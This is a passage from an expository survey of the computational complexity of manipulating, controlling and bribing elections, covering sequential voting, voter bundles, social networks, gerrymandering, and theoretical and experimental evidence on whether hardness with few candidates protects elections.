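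The difficulty can also depend on how the organizer collects preferences. Under the cup rule, the decision is easy if each voter has either submitted a full ranking or said nothing. Walsh proves that it is coNP-complete with four candidates if voters may have compared only some pairs. In the proof, a meets b, the winner meets c, and the winner of that contest meets d. Several voters have said only that they prefer a to c. For c to win the tournament, b must beat a and c must then beat b. A voter who prefers a to c cannot help with both, because ranking c above b and b above a would put c above a. The other votes let c win only if these voters can be split into two groups of equal weight; otherwise d wins. With three candidates, checking four ways of completing the ballots is enough to settle the question.

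### Voting one after another

In some elections the voters vote in turn. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, consider a manipulator who has seen the earlier votes and knows which later voters belong to the coalition, but not how the others will vote. The manipulator wants to guarantee an acceptable winner however the others vote. The plan cannot be a fixed list of ballots, because later manipulators may have to respond to votes not yet cast.

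This is manageable when there are few candidates and all voters have equal weight. Only the vote totals so far and the order of the remaining voters matter, so an algorithm can work backwards from the last voter through every possible combination of totals. If the weights differ, the totals can take too many values for this method.

When votes are weighted, two candidates are enough to make manipulation hard under plurality if the manipulator needs a sole winner. Suppose the manipulator would accept either candidate but not a tie, and has a vote of weight 0. Nobody has voted yet, and three outsiders with weights 1, 2 and 3 will vote later. They can produce a tie by voting 3 to 3, but with weights 1, 1 and 4 they could not. In general, the outsiders can tie exactly when their weights can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so deciding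 whether the manipulator can rule out a tie is coNP-hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that if a tie counts as success, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of candidates.

Under veto, weighted sequential manipulation is hard from three candidates even when ties count as success. Suppose the coalition prefers a to b and b to c. The problem then depends on what it will accept:

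- If only a is acceptable, the manipulators have to divide their vetoes between b and c. This includes ordinary weighted manipulation, so it is NP-hard.
- If either a or b is acceptable, the manipulators all veto c. Their opponents then have to divide their vetoes between a and b to make c the sole winner, and ruling this out is coNP-hard.

With a fourth candidate, d, whom the coalition likes least, both sides may have to divide their vetoes at the same time. If a and b are acceptable to the coalition, it spreads its vetoes over c and d while its opponents spread theirs over a and b, and the result depends on which side can divide its vetoes more effectively.

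Hemaspaandra and colleagues measure the difference by how many queries to an NP solver an algorithm would need. One query is enough with three candidates, but with four the problem is complete for the class that allows polynomially many queries, and it stays in that class with more candidates.

### Voters who bring others

The votes can also be known and equal in weight, but linked. A television advertisement may bring out a whole audience, and one person who decides to vote may persuade friends to come along. Bulteau, Chen and colleagues model this in *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2014) by giving each potential voter a *bundle*, the set of voters who join the election if that person does. The attacker may recruit at most k people, and the other voters in their bundles do not count toward this limit.

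This problem is hard with two candidates under plurality, the smallest number for which an attacker has anything to change. The proof uses *Set Cover*, the NP-complete problem of choosing at most k sets from a collection so that together they contain every element. Take the elements 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and k = 2. Each element becomes a voter who supports p, and each set becomes an organizer who supports the rival, a:

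| Organizer | Brings these supporters of p |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 |

Two other voters are already taking part, and both support a. If the attacker recruits A and C, p receives four votes and a's total rises from two to four, so they tie. If the attacker recruits A and B, voter 2 still votes only once, and p loses 3 to 4. Recruiting voters 1 to 4 directly doesn't help, because each of their bundles also contains two more supporters of a.

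In general, with n elements, a starts with n − k votes and k organizers raise this to n. So p needs all n of its supporters, and the attacker can get them only by finding k sets that cover every element. The translation also shows that the problem is W[2]-hard with parameter k. Since W[2] contains W[1], this is again evidence that no FPT algorithm exists. The attacker can still try every group of k people, but the exponent in the running time grows with k.

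Enumeration by vote type fails because two voters with the same ranking may bring different people. In the example, all three organizers vote for a, but replacing C with B changes the result. Weights cannot represent these links, because the combined effect of two bundles depends on how much they overlap.

Bulteau and colleagues show that the problem is FPT in the number of candidates again if bundles are *anonymous*, meaning that voters with the same ranking have the same bundle and each bundle contains either all or none of the potential voters with a given ranking. An advertisement aimed at supporters of certain candidates might work this way. Their proof uses an integer program with one unknown per ranking, but the version in the 2014 preprint counts voters twice when the chosen bundles overlap. A direct search avoids this mistake. There are at most m! different bundles and no reason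 to choose one twice, so with three candidates the attacker has at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations to try.

Small bundles alone don't make the problem easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) covers adding and deleting voters, either to elect a candidate or to defeat one. All four problems are W[1]-hard in the number of people the attacker recruits or removes, even with two candidates and at most three voters per bundle.

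The problems can be solved in polynomial time if the bundles are also *symmetric*, meaning that if Ann brings Bob, Bob brings Ann. Each person then has links to at most two others, so the links form separate chains and rings. The algorithm finds the best choices for short stretches of a chain and combines them into longer ones. Both restrictions are necessary, since the problems are again W[2]-hard with two candidates when symmetric bundles can be any size.

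### Messages on a social network

On a social network, recruiting one person can influence others through their connections. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who pays to give news articles to chosen voters, from whom they spread to contacts. Each article raises or lowers one candidate's standing with everyone it reaches, and each voter then votes for their favourite. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that finding the best way to spend a limited budget is NP-hard with three candidates.

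Their proof also uses Set Cover. In a version of the previous example, p and a have nine votes each and b has seven. The attacker can buy three articles and wants p to win outright. The voters who support a or b dislike p too much for three articles to win them over, so p can win only if a loses votes without b gaining too many.

1. Seven of a's supporters form a group in which everyone is in contact with everyone else. An article in favour of b that reaches one of them reaches them all, and all seven switch. Now a has two votes and b has 14.
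2. The original seven supporters of b are the organizers A, B and C and the voters 1 to 4, with links from each organizer to the same voters as before. The other two articles have to move at least six of these seven from b to a.
3. Articles in favour of a that start with organizers A and C reach both organizers and all four voters. Then a and b have eight votes each, and p wins with nine. If the articles start with A and B, they reach only five people, and b ties with p at nine.

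If no set cover exists, the attacker cannot improve p's margin. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tiny fraction of the best possible improvement would therefore solve Set Cover, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

This hardness result applies only when the budget is too small to win over the most reluctant voter. With a larger budget, a greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve a fraction of the best possible improvement, and that fraction depends on the budget and on how reluctant the voters are. But finding the exact optimum is NP-hard with four candidates, even when the network is a single line.

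The operator of a network could instead add or remove links without changing the articles. With two candidates, the operator can add every possible link if all the articles favour p, or remove every link if they are all against p. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that choosing the links is hard when articles can favour different candidates, even with only two candidates and no limit on how many links the operator may change.

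In both attacks, counting voters by ranking leaves out the information that matters, because an article's effect depends on whom its readers can reach.

### Drawing districts

An electoral district usually has to be connected, so voters with identical preferences in different places are not interchangeable.

Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2023), in *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs*, represent a map as a network of counties with links between neighbours. Each county supports one candidate, and the attacker must divide the map into a given number of connected districts so that p wins at least a target number of them. They prove that this is NP-complete with two candidates, even if every county has one vote. The proof is a reduction from the problem of choosing a given number of points in a network with no two of them neighbours.

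*Gerrymandering on graphs* (2021) reports that with weighted counties the problem is NP-complete for two candidates and two districts, even if every county borders every other, so that any division is allowed. Here p has to win more districts than the rival, which with two districts means winning both. Suppose p's supporters live in counties of weight 2, 4 and 6, and the rival's in two counties of weight 5. If both of the rival's counties are in one district, the rival has 10 votes there, and p can at best tie while keeping a county for the other district. So each district must contain one of the rival's counties, and p needs a weight of 6 in each. Putting 2 and 4 in one district and 6 in the other achieves this. If p's counties instead have weights 2, 2 and 8, p can win only one district.

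On simpler maps, the number of candidates matters more. *The Complexity of Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (Bentert, Koana and Niedermeier, 2021) considers weighted maps that form a *tree*, where exactly one route connects any two counties. On these maps, the problem is solvable in polynomial time with two parties but NP-hard with three, by a reduction from a version of Partition. If the counties form a single line, it is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of parties.

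Dippel and colleagues also give an algorithm for maps with only a few layers. The first layer is the counties on the map's outer edge, the second is the counties on the edge once the first layer is removed, and so on. For a fixed number of layers and candidates, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the counties' weights are small. They consider this case realistic because the networks from practical maps have few layers.

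## Whether hardness with few candidates protects an election in practice

A proof that manipulation is NP-complete with three candidates means that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm gives the right answer for every election. An organizer who relies on such a proof as a defence also needs their own election to be one of the difficult ones. Most theoretical and experimental work on the question suggests that difficult elections are rare.

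### The case for relying on hardness

Conitzer and colleagues defend hardness partly by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Some rules give voters no reason to lie if all preferences are single-peaked, but an organizer can't be sure that they are. Electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter also removes the incentive to lie, but a rule has to be almost entirely random to achieve this. Hardness requires neither single-peaked preferences nor a random rule. Conitzer and colleagues expect it to matter most when software agents vote, because a programmer can write a manipulation strategy once and copy it to many agents.

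When voters are weighted, the attacker's problem is already hard with three candidates under Borda, veto, STV and plurality with runoff, so the organizer doesn't need an unusual rule or a long ballot to get this hardness. Real attackers rarely know every vote, but this doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because full knowledge is a special case of uncertainty.

The argument that hardness protects elections with few candidates doesn't apply to most public elections. With few candidates, enumeration or an integer program can find an attack if all votes count equally, voters act independently and the attacker knows the votes. The argument therefore applies mainly to voters with unequal weights, such as shareholders and parliamentary groups.

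### How close a hard election has to be

Veto with three candidates shows why manipulating a weighted election is difficult. The candidate with the least veto weight wins, so the manipulators never veto their preferred candidate p and divide their vetoes between a and b. Suppose the other voters' vetoes weigh 5 against a, 2 against b and 9 against p. Manipulators with weights 2, 4 and 6 can make p a co-winner if the one with weight 4 vetoes a and the other two veto b, which brings the totals to 9 against a, 10 against b and 9 against p. Manipulators with weights 3, 3 and 6 cannot. They must add at least 4 to a's total, which takes at least 6 of their weight, and the 6 that remain bring b only to 8, one short of p's total.

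Both coalitions have a *surplus* of 1, which is the total weight of vetoes that a and b will have between them (5 + 2 + 12 = 19) minus twice p's total. If the surplus is negative, p cannot win. The coalition doesn't have to divide its vetoes precisely between a and b if the surplus is large.

Suppose the manipulators decide one after another, heaviest first, and each vetoes whichever rival has fewer vetoes so far. This greedy procedure solves the first example. It fails when the only other votes are six vetoes against p and the manipulators have weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, because it gives one rival 7 vetoes and the other 5, although the coalition could have given each rival 6.

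The procedure can miss a plan only if the surplus is smaller than the weight of one manipulator. Suppose b ends with too few vetoes. If none of the manipulators vetoed a, they all vetoed b, so no plan could have worked. Otherwise, let w be the weight of the last manipulator who vetoed a. Just before that veto, a had no more vetoes than b, so a finishes at most w ahead of b. Since b finishes with fewer vetoes than p, the surplus is less than w.

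Such a small surplus is unlikely when many voters act independently. In Walsh (2009), *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, each of n voters has a random weight between 0 and some maximum and vetoes a random candidate. The typical size of the surplus then grows with √n, while no manipulator's weight exceeds the maximum. Under a normal approximation, the chance that the surplus falls in the range where the greedy procedure can fail is at most about 0.49/√n, which is about 5% with 100 voters and 0.5% with 10,000.

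### Elections chosen to be difficult

Random votes may not be a fair test, since real elections could be harder. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to answer this objection by defining a kind of probability distribution that favours difficult elections. A *junta distribution* has to meet five conditions:

- The problem is still NP-hard on the elections that can occur.
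- The probability that the manipulators can succeed stays away from both 0 and 1, so always giving the same answer is often wrong.
- Every election has probability zero or a probability that is not extremely small for its size.
- The distribution treats all of p's rivals alike.
- The manipulators can never make p win by all casting the same vote.

For a fixed number of candidates, Procaccia and Rosenschein construct such a distribution and prove that a greedy algorithm usually gives the right answer on it. Their theorem covers every scoring rule that gives last place fewer points than any other place, including Borda and veto. The algorithm errs with probability at most 1 divided by a polynomial in the input size. They also prove that the algorithm usually succeeds under a uniform distribution.

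The argument extends to a single manipulator who knows only a probability distribution over the other votes and can draw samples from it. This result covers all voting rules with a fixed number of candidates, but it depends on an unproven conjecture about junta distributions.

Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2007), in *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying*, question how much success on a junta distribution proves. They consider only the first three conditions, which are meant to apply to problems beyond voting. For an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, they put almost half the probability on one formula that is obviously satisfiable and almost half on one that is obviously not. All other formulas of the same length share the tiny remainder. This distribution meets the three conditions, and an algorithm that recognizes only those two formulas is almost always right, but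 few people would conclude from this that the problem is usually easy.

The construction doesn't refute the result on voting, which also uses the last two conditions. But Procaccia and Rosenschein hope, and do not prove, that an algorithm that works on a junta distribution also works on other reasonable distributions.

Erdélyi and colleagues also object to the term "average-case complexity". An algorithm that is usually right may be slow on average if it must also solve the remaining cases. If an algorithm is fast except on one input in 50, where it needs 2^50 steps, it averages more than 20 trillion steps. An organizer may care little about this distinction, because an attacker who succeeds in 49 elections out of 50 is already a serious problem.

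### Can a rule be usually hard to manipulate?

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, avoid choosing a particular distribution. Their attacker wants to know every candidate the coalition can make win. Their algorithm works for any rule whose winner is easy to compute:

1. Choose any ballots for the manipulators and compute the winner, x.
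2. For each other candidate y, have all the manipulators rank y first and x last, and compute the winner again.
3. If the winner is no longer x, report both winners and stop.
4. If x wins every time, report only x.

With m candidates, this takes at most m winner computations. It finds the right answer whenever the election meets two conditions:

- *The election is weakly monotone.* If x still wins when all the manipulators rank y first and x last, then no other coalition ballots can make y win.
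- *The manipulators can make exactly two candidates win.*

So if both conditions hold in, say, 85% of the elections that manipulators can influence, the algorithm solves at least 85% of them. A rule cannot be usually hard to manipulate if most such elections meet both conditions.

The first condition is easy to defend because a ballot that ranks a candidate higher should normally help that candidate. All the rules tested here except STV and plurality with runoff guarantee this. A rule could make manipulation hard by counting a ballot only if it contains the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but Conitzer and Sandholm dismiss such a rule as unsatisfactory.

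For the second condition, they argue that candidates' scores tend to separate as the number of voters grows. The top two candidates are seldom close enough for a small coalition to change the result, and the top three are that close even less often. In their experiments with common rules, a large fraction of manipulable elections met both conditions.

The argument is weaker for large coalitions. In the Borda election built from the integers 1, 2, 3, the manipulators hold 36 of the 70 votes and can make any of the three candidates win, but the algorithm reports only a and b and misses p. For the integers 1, 1, 4, it also reports a and b, this time correctly. The attacker can't tell from these identical answers which one is incomplete. But in both elections the coalition holds more than half the votes. Hardness doesn't always require such a large coalition, since the manipulators in the STV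 construction held only 12 of 53 votes.

### Experiments with weighted vetoes

Walsh tested weighted veto elections using an algorithm for Partition. The numbers to divide are the manipulators' weights and the gap between the vetoes already cast against a and b. In the first example above, the weights are 2, 4 and 6, and the gap is 3. The most even division is 3 + 4 against 2 + 6, a difference of 1. The manipulators succeed exactly when the smallest possible difference is no larger than the surplus. The surplus here is 1, so they succeed. If the weights were 3, 3 and 6 instead, the smallest difference would be 3 and they would fail.

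Each data point in the experiments came from 10,000 random elections with three candidates. In the first set, the weights ranged up to 256. The chance that s manipulators could make p win, with n other voters, was close to

1 − ⅔ · e^(−s/√n).

With 100 other voters, this gives 33% for no manipulators, 75% for ten and 91% for twenty. The algorithm needed only a few steps of search even where the answer changes from mostly "no" to mostly "yes", which is where the hardest cases of many NP-complete problems occur. Raising the maximum weight to 65,536 or drawing the weights from a normal distribution made no noticeable difference.

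Walsh explains this with a heuristic argument, not a proof. When s random weights are divided into two groups as evenly as possible, the groups typically differ by about √s/2^s of the maximum weight. For 20 manipulators, that is a few millionths. A hard search is likely only if the surplus is about that small. When n is large, the surplus is usually much larger or negative.

Hard cases did appear when the votes were strongly correlated. In these "hung" elections, everyone outside the coalition vetoes p, and the coalition has exactly twice the total weight of those voters. This leaves no surplus, so the manipulators must split their weight exactly in half. The search became much harder when the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators. For a coalition of 30, this means weights of up to about a billion.

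A single extra voter made these elections easy again if that voter's random veto had a weight similar to the manipulators'. Suppose others have cast vetoes of weight 6 against p and the manipulators have weights 2, 2 and 8. The manipulators fail because they cannot split their weight evenly between p's rivals, a and b. If another voter vetoes a with weight 2, a needs only 4 more, so the manipulators succeed by giving 4 to a and 8 to b. If that voter vetoes p instead, the rivals need a total veto weight of 16 and the manipulators have only 12, so they can tell without searching that they will fail.

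Walsh also states that veto with m candidates becomes a problem of dividing numbers into m − 1 groups. For more than three candidates, this needs the added condition that vetoes already cast against different rivals stay in separate groups. Suppose rivals a and b already have 3 vetoes each, rival d has none and p has 6, and there are two manipulators of weight 6. The numbers 3, 3, 6 and 6 can be divided into three equal groups (3 + 3, 6 and 6), but this puts the vetoes against a and b in the same group. The attack is impossible, because all three rivals need more vetoes and there are only two manipulators.

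These experiments date from 2009 and use artificial votes. They support the view that hard elections are rare when voters act independently, but parliamentary groups and large shareholders may not act independently.

### Experiments with real ballots

*Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann, 2014) tests the commercial solver CPLEX on control problems, using a desktop computer. The votes came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data that includes elections, sports competitions and search-engine rankings. The attacker had to make the first candidate on the list the sole winner by deleting as few voters or candidates as possible. The table gives running times in seconds for 523 data sets with fewer than ten candidates and six with at least 200. In the first row, a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate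 head to head.

| Rule | What the attacker deletes | Fewer than 10 candidates: median | Maximum | At least 200 candidates: median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | voters | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Plurality | candidates | 0.016 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Maximin | voters | 0.016 | 0.22 | 17 | 28 |
| Bucklin | voters | 0.031 | 0.28 | 48 | 93 |
| Bucklin | candidates | 0.032 | 470 | 12,410 | 30,467 |

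The solver found the best attack, or proved that none existed, in every case, and the slowest took about eight and a half hours. In a separate test with Borda-like scores, the largest election had 299,664 voters and five candidates, and no instance took longer than 3.5 seconds.

These times do not show the full advantage of having few candidates. Polyakovskiy and colleagues gave every voter a separate unknown, even in an election with 14,081 voters and only three candidates, which has at most six vote types. Solving the candidate-deletion problem for a plurality election with 5,000 voters and ten candidates took 324 seconds, but a computer could check all 2⁹ = 512 sets of candidates in well under a second. The same applies to the Bucklin election that took 470 seconds, which had at most 256 sets to check.

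Polyakovskiy and colleagues conclude that a hardness proof does not securely protect an election against these attacks. Their conclusion is convincing for elections with many candidates, where the problems they solved are NP-hard. But their voters all had equal weight, so the experiments provide little evidence about weighted voters, the main source of hardness with few candidates. The programs and the computer are also more than a decade old, so the running times don't show what a current solver could do.

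### Votes that can be divided

In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) ask which hardness results depend on voters being indivisible. They model the electorate as a continuous mass, such as 50% of one type and 25% of each of two others, and allow a briber to change any fraction of a type.

In the Borda election with 6, 3 and 3 voters, 1.5 bribes would have been enough, but the briber needed 2 because voters can't be divided. The continuous model allows fractions of a voter, so its answer is one-eighth of the electorate. With 120 voters in the same proportions, one-eighth is 15, which is also the exact answer for whole voters. The model describes the share of voters who must be bribed as an electorate grows in fixed proportions, whereas a compact vote list still describes separate voters.

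For a fixed number of candidates, the bribery program keeps the same unknowns and inequalities but no longer requires whole numbers. With three candidates and a scoring rule, it is an ordinary linear program with 36 unknowns, so the attacker does not need Lenstra's theorem. Rules such as Copeland still need several programs, but how many depends only on the number of candidates.

The change is greater for weighted voters. The Borda coalition with weights 6, 6 and 24 failed because each of p's rivals had to be second on ballots with a total weight of 18. If the heaviest manipulator can divide its 24 votes, it can cast 6 as p, a, b and 18 as p, b, a, while the two lighter manipulators rank p, a, b. Both rivals then finish with 69 points, and p wins with 72. Partition is hard only because the numbers can't be split, so a hardness proof based on it no longer works when voters can divide their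 weight.

Very few manipulators have to split their votes. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with at most as many nonzero unknowns as constraints. Under a scoring rule with m candidates, the program has one constraint for each manipulator and one for each of p's m − 1 rivals. Every manipulator needs at least one nonzero unknown, so at most m − 1 of them need more than one. With three candidates, for example, at most two members of a coalition of 200 have to split their votes. An organizer who wants to keep whatever protection Partition offers would therefore have to stop even a single large shareholder from dividing a block of shares.

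Koutecký and colleagues describe an earlier result by Xia and colleagues in which only the manipulators could divide their votes. A manipulator could, for example, give one-quarter of a vote to the ranking p, a, b and three-quarters to p, b, a. Xia and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for coalitional manipulation under scoring rules in this setting.

The continuous model also makes many attacks easier when the number of candidates is unlimited. For Borda, the results are:

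| Attack | Separate voters | Continuous electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery with a price for each voter | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Deleting voters | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Shift bribery | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Swap bribery, every swap costs 1 | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Swap bribery, any prices | NP-complete | NP-hard |

With many candidates, a linear program that lists every possible new ranking is too large to write down. For priced bribery, Koutecký and colleagues start from the program's *dual*, a companion linear program with the same optimal value. It has a number for each rival that measures how much lowering that rival's score helps p. To find the ranking that helps p most according to these numbers, the algorithm puts p first and then sorts the rivals in increasing order of their numbers. Sorting is fast and avoids going through all m! rankings.

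Swap bribery is harder because the best new ranking also depends on the price of each swap. When every swap costs 1, the briber can consider only moving p upwards, which leaves at most m possible rankings for each type. Koutecký and colleagues show that with arbitrary prices, finding the best ranking can be as hard as a known scheduling problem. Each rival represents a job, and very high swap prices force some jobs to come before others. Swap bribery is then NP-hard even if the briber can change only one type of voter.

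This hardness comes from the number of possible rankings, not from the difficulty of dividing weights evenly, so making votes divisible can't remove it. With three candidates, the briber has only six rankings to compare.
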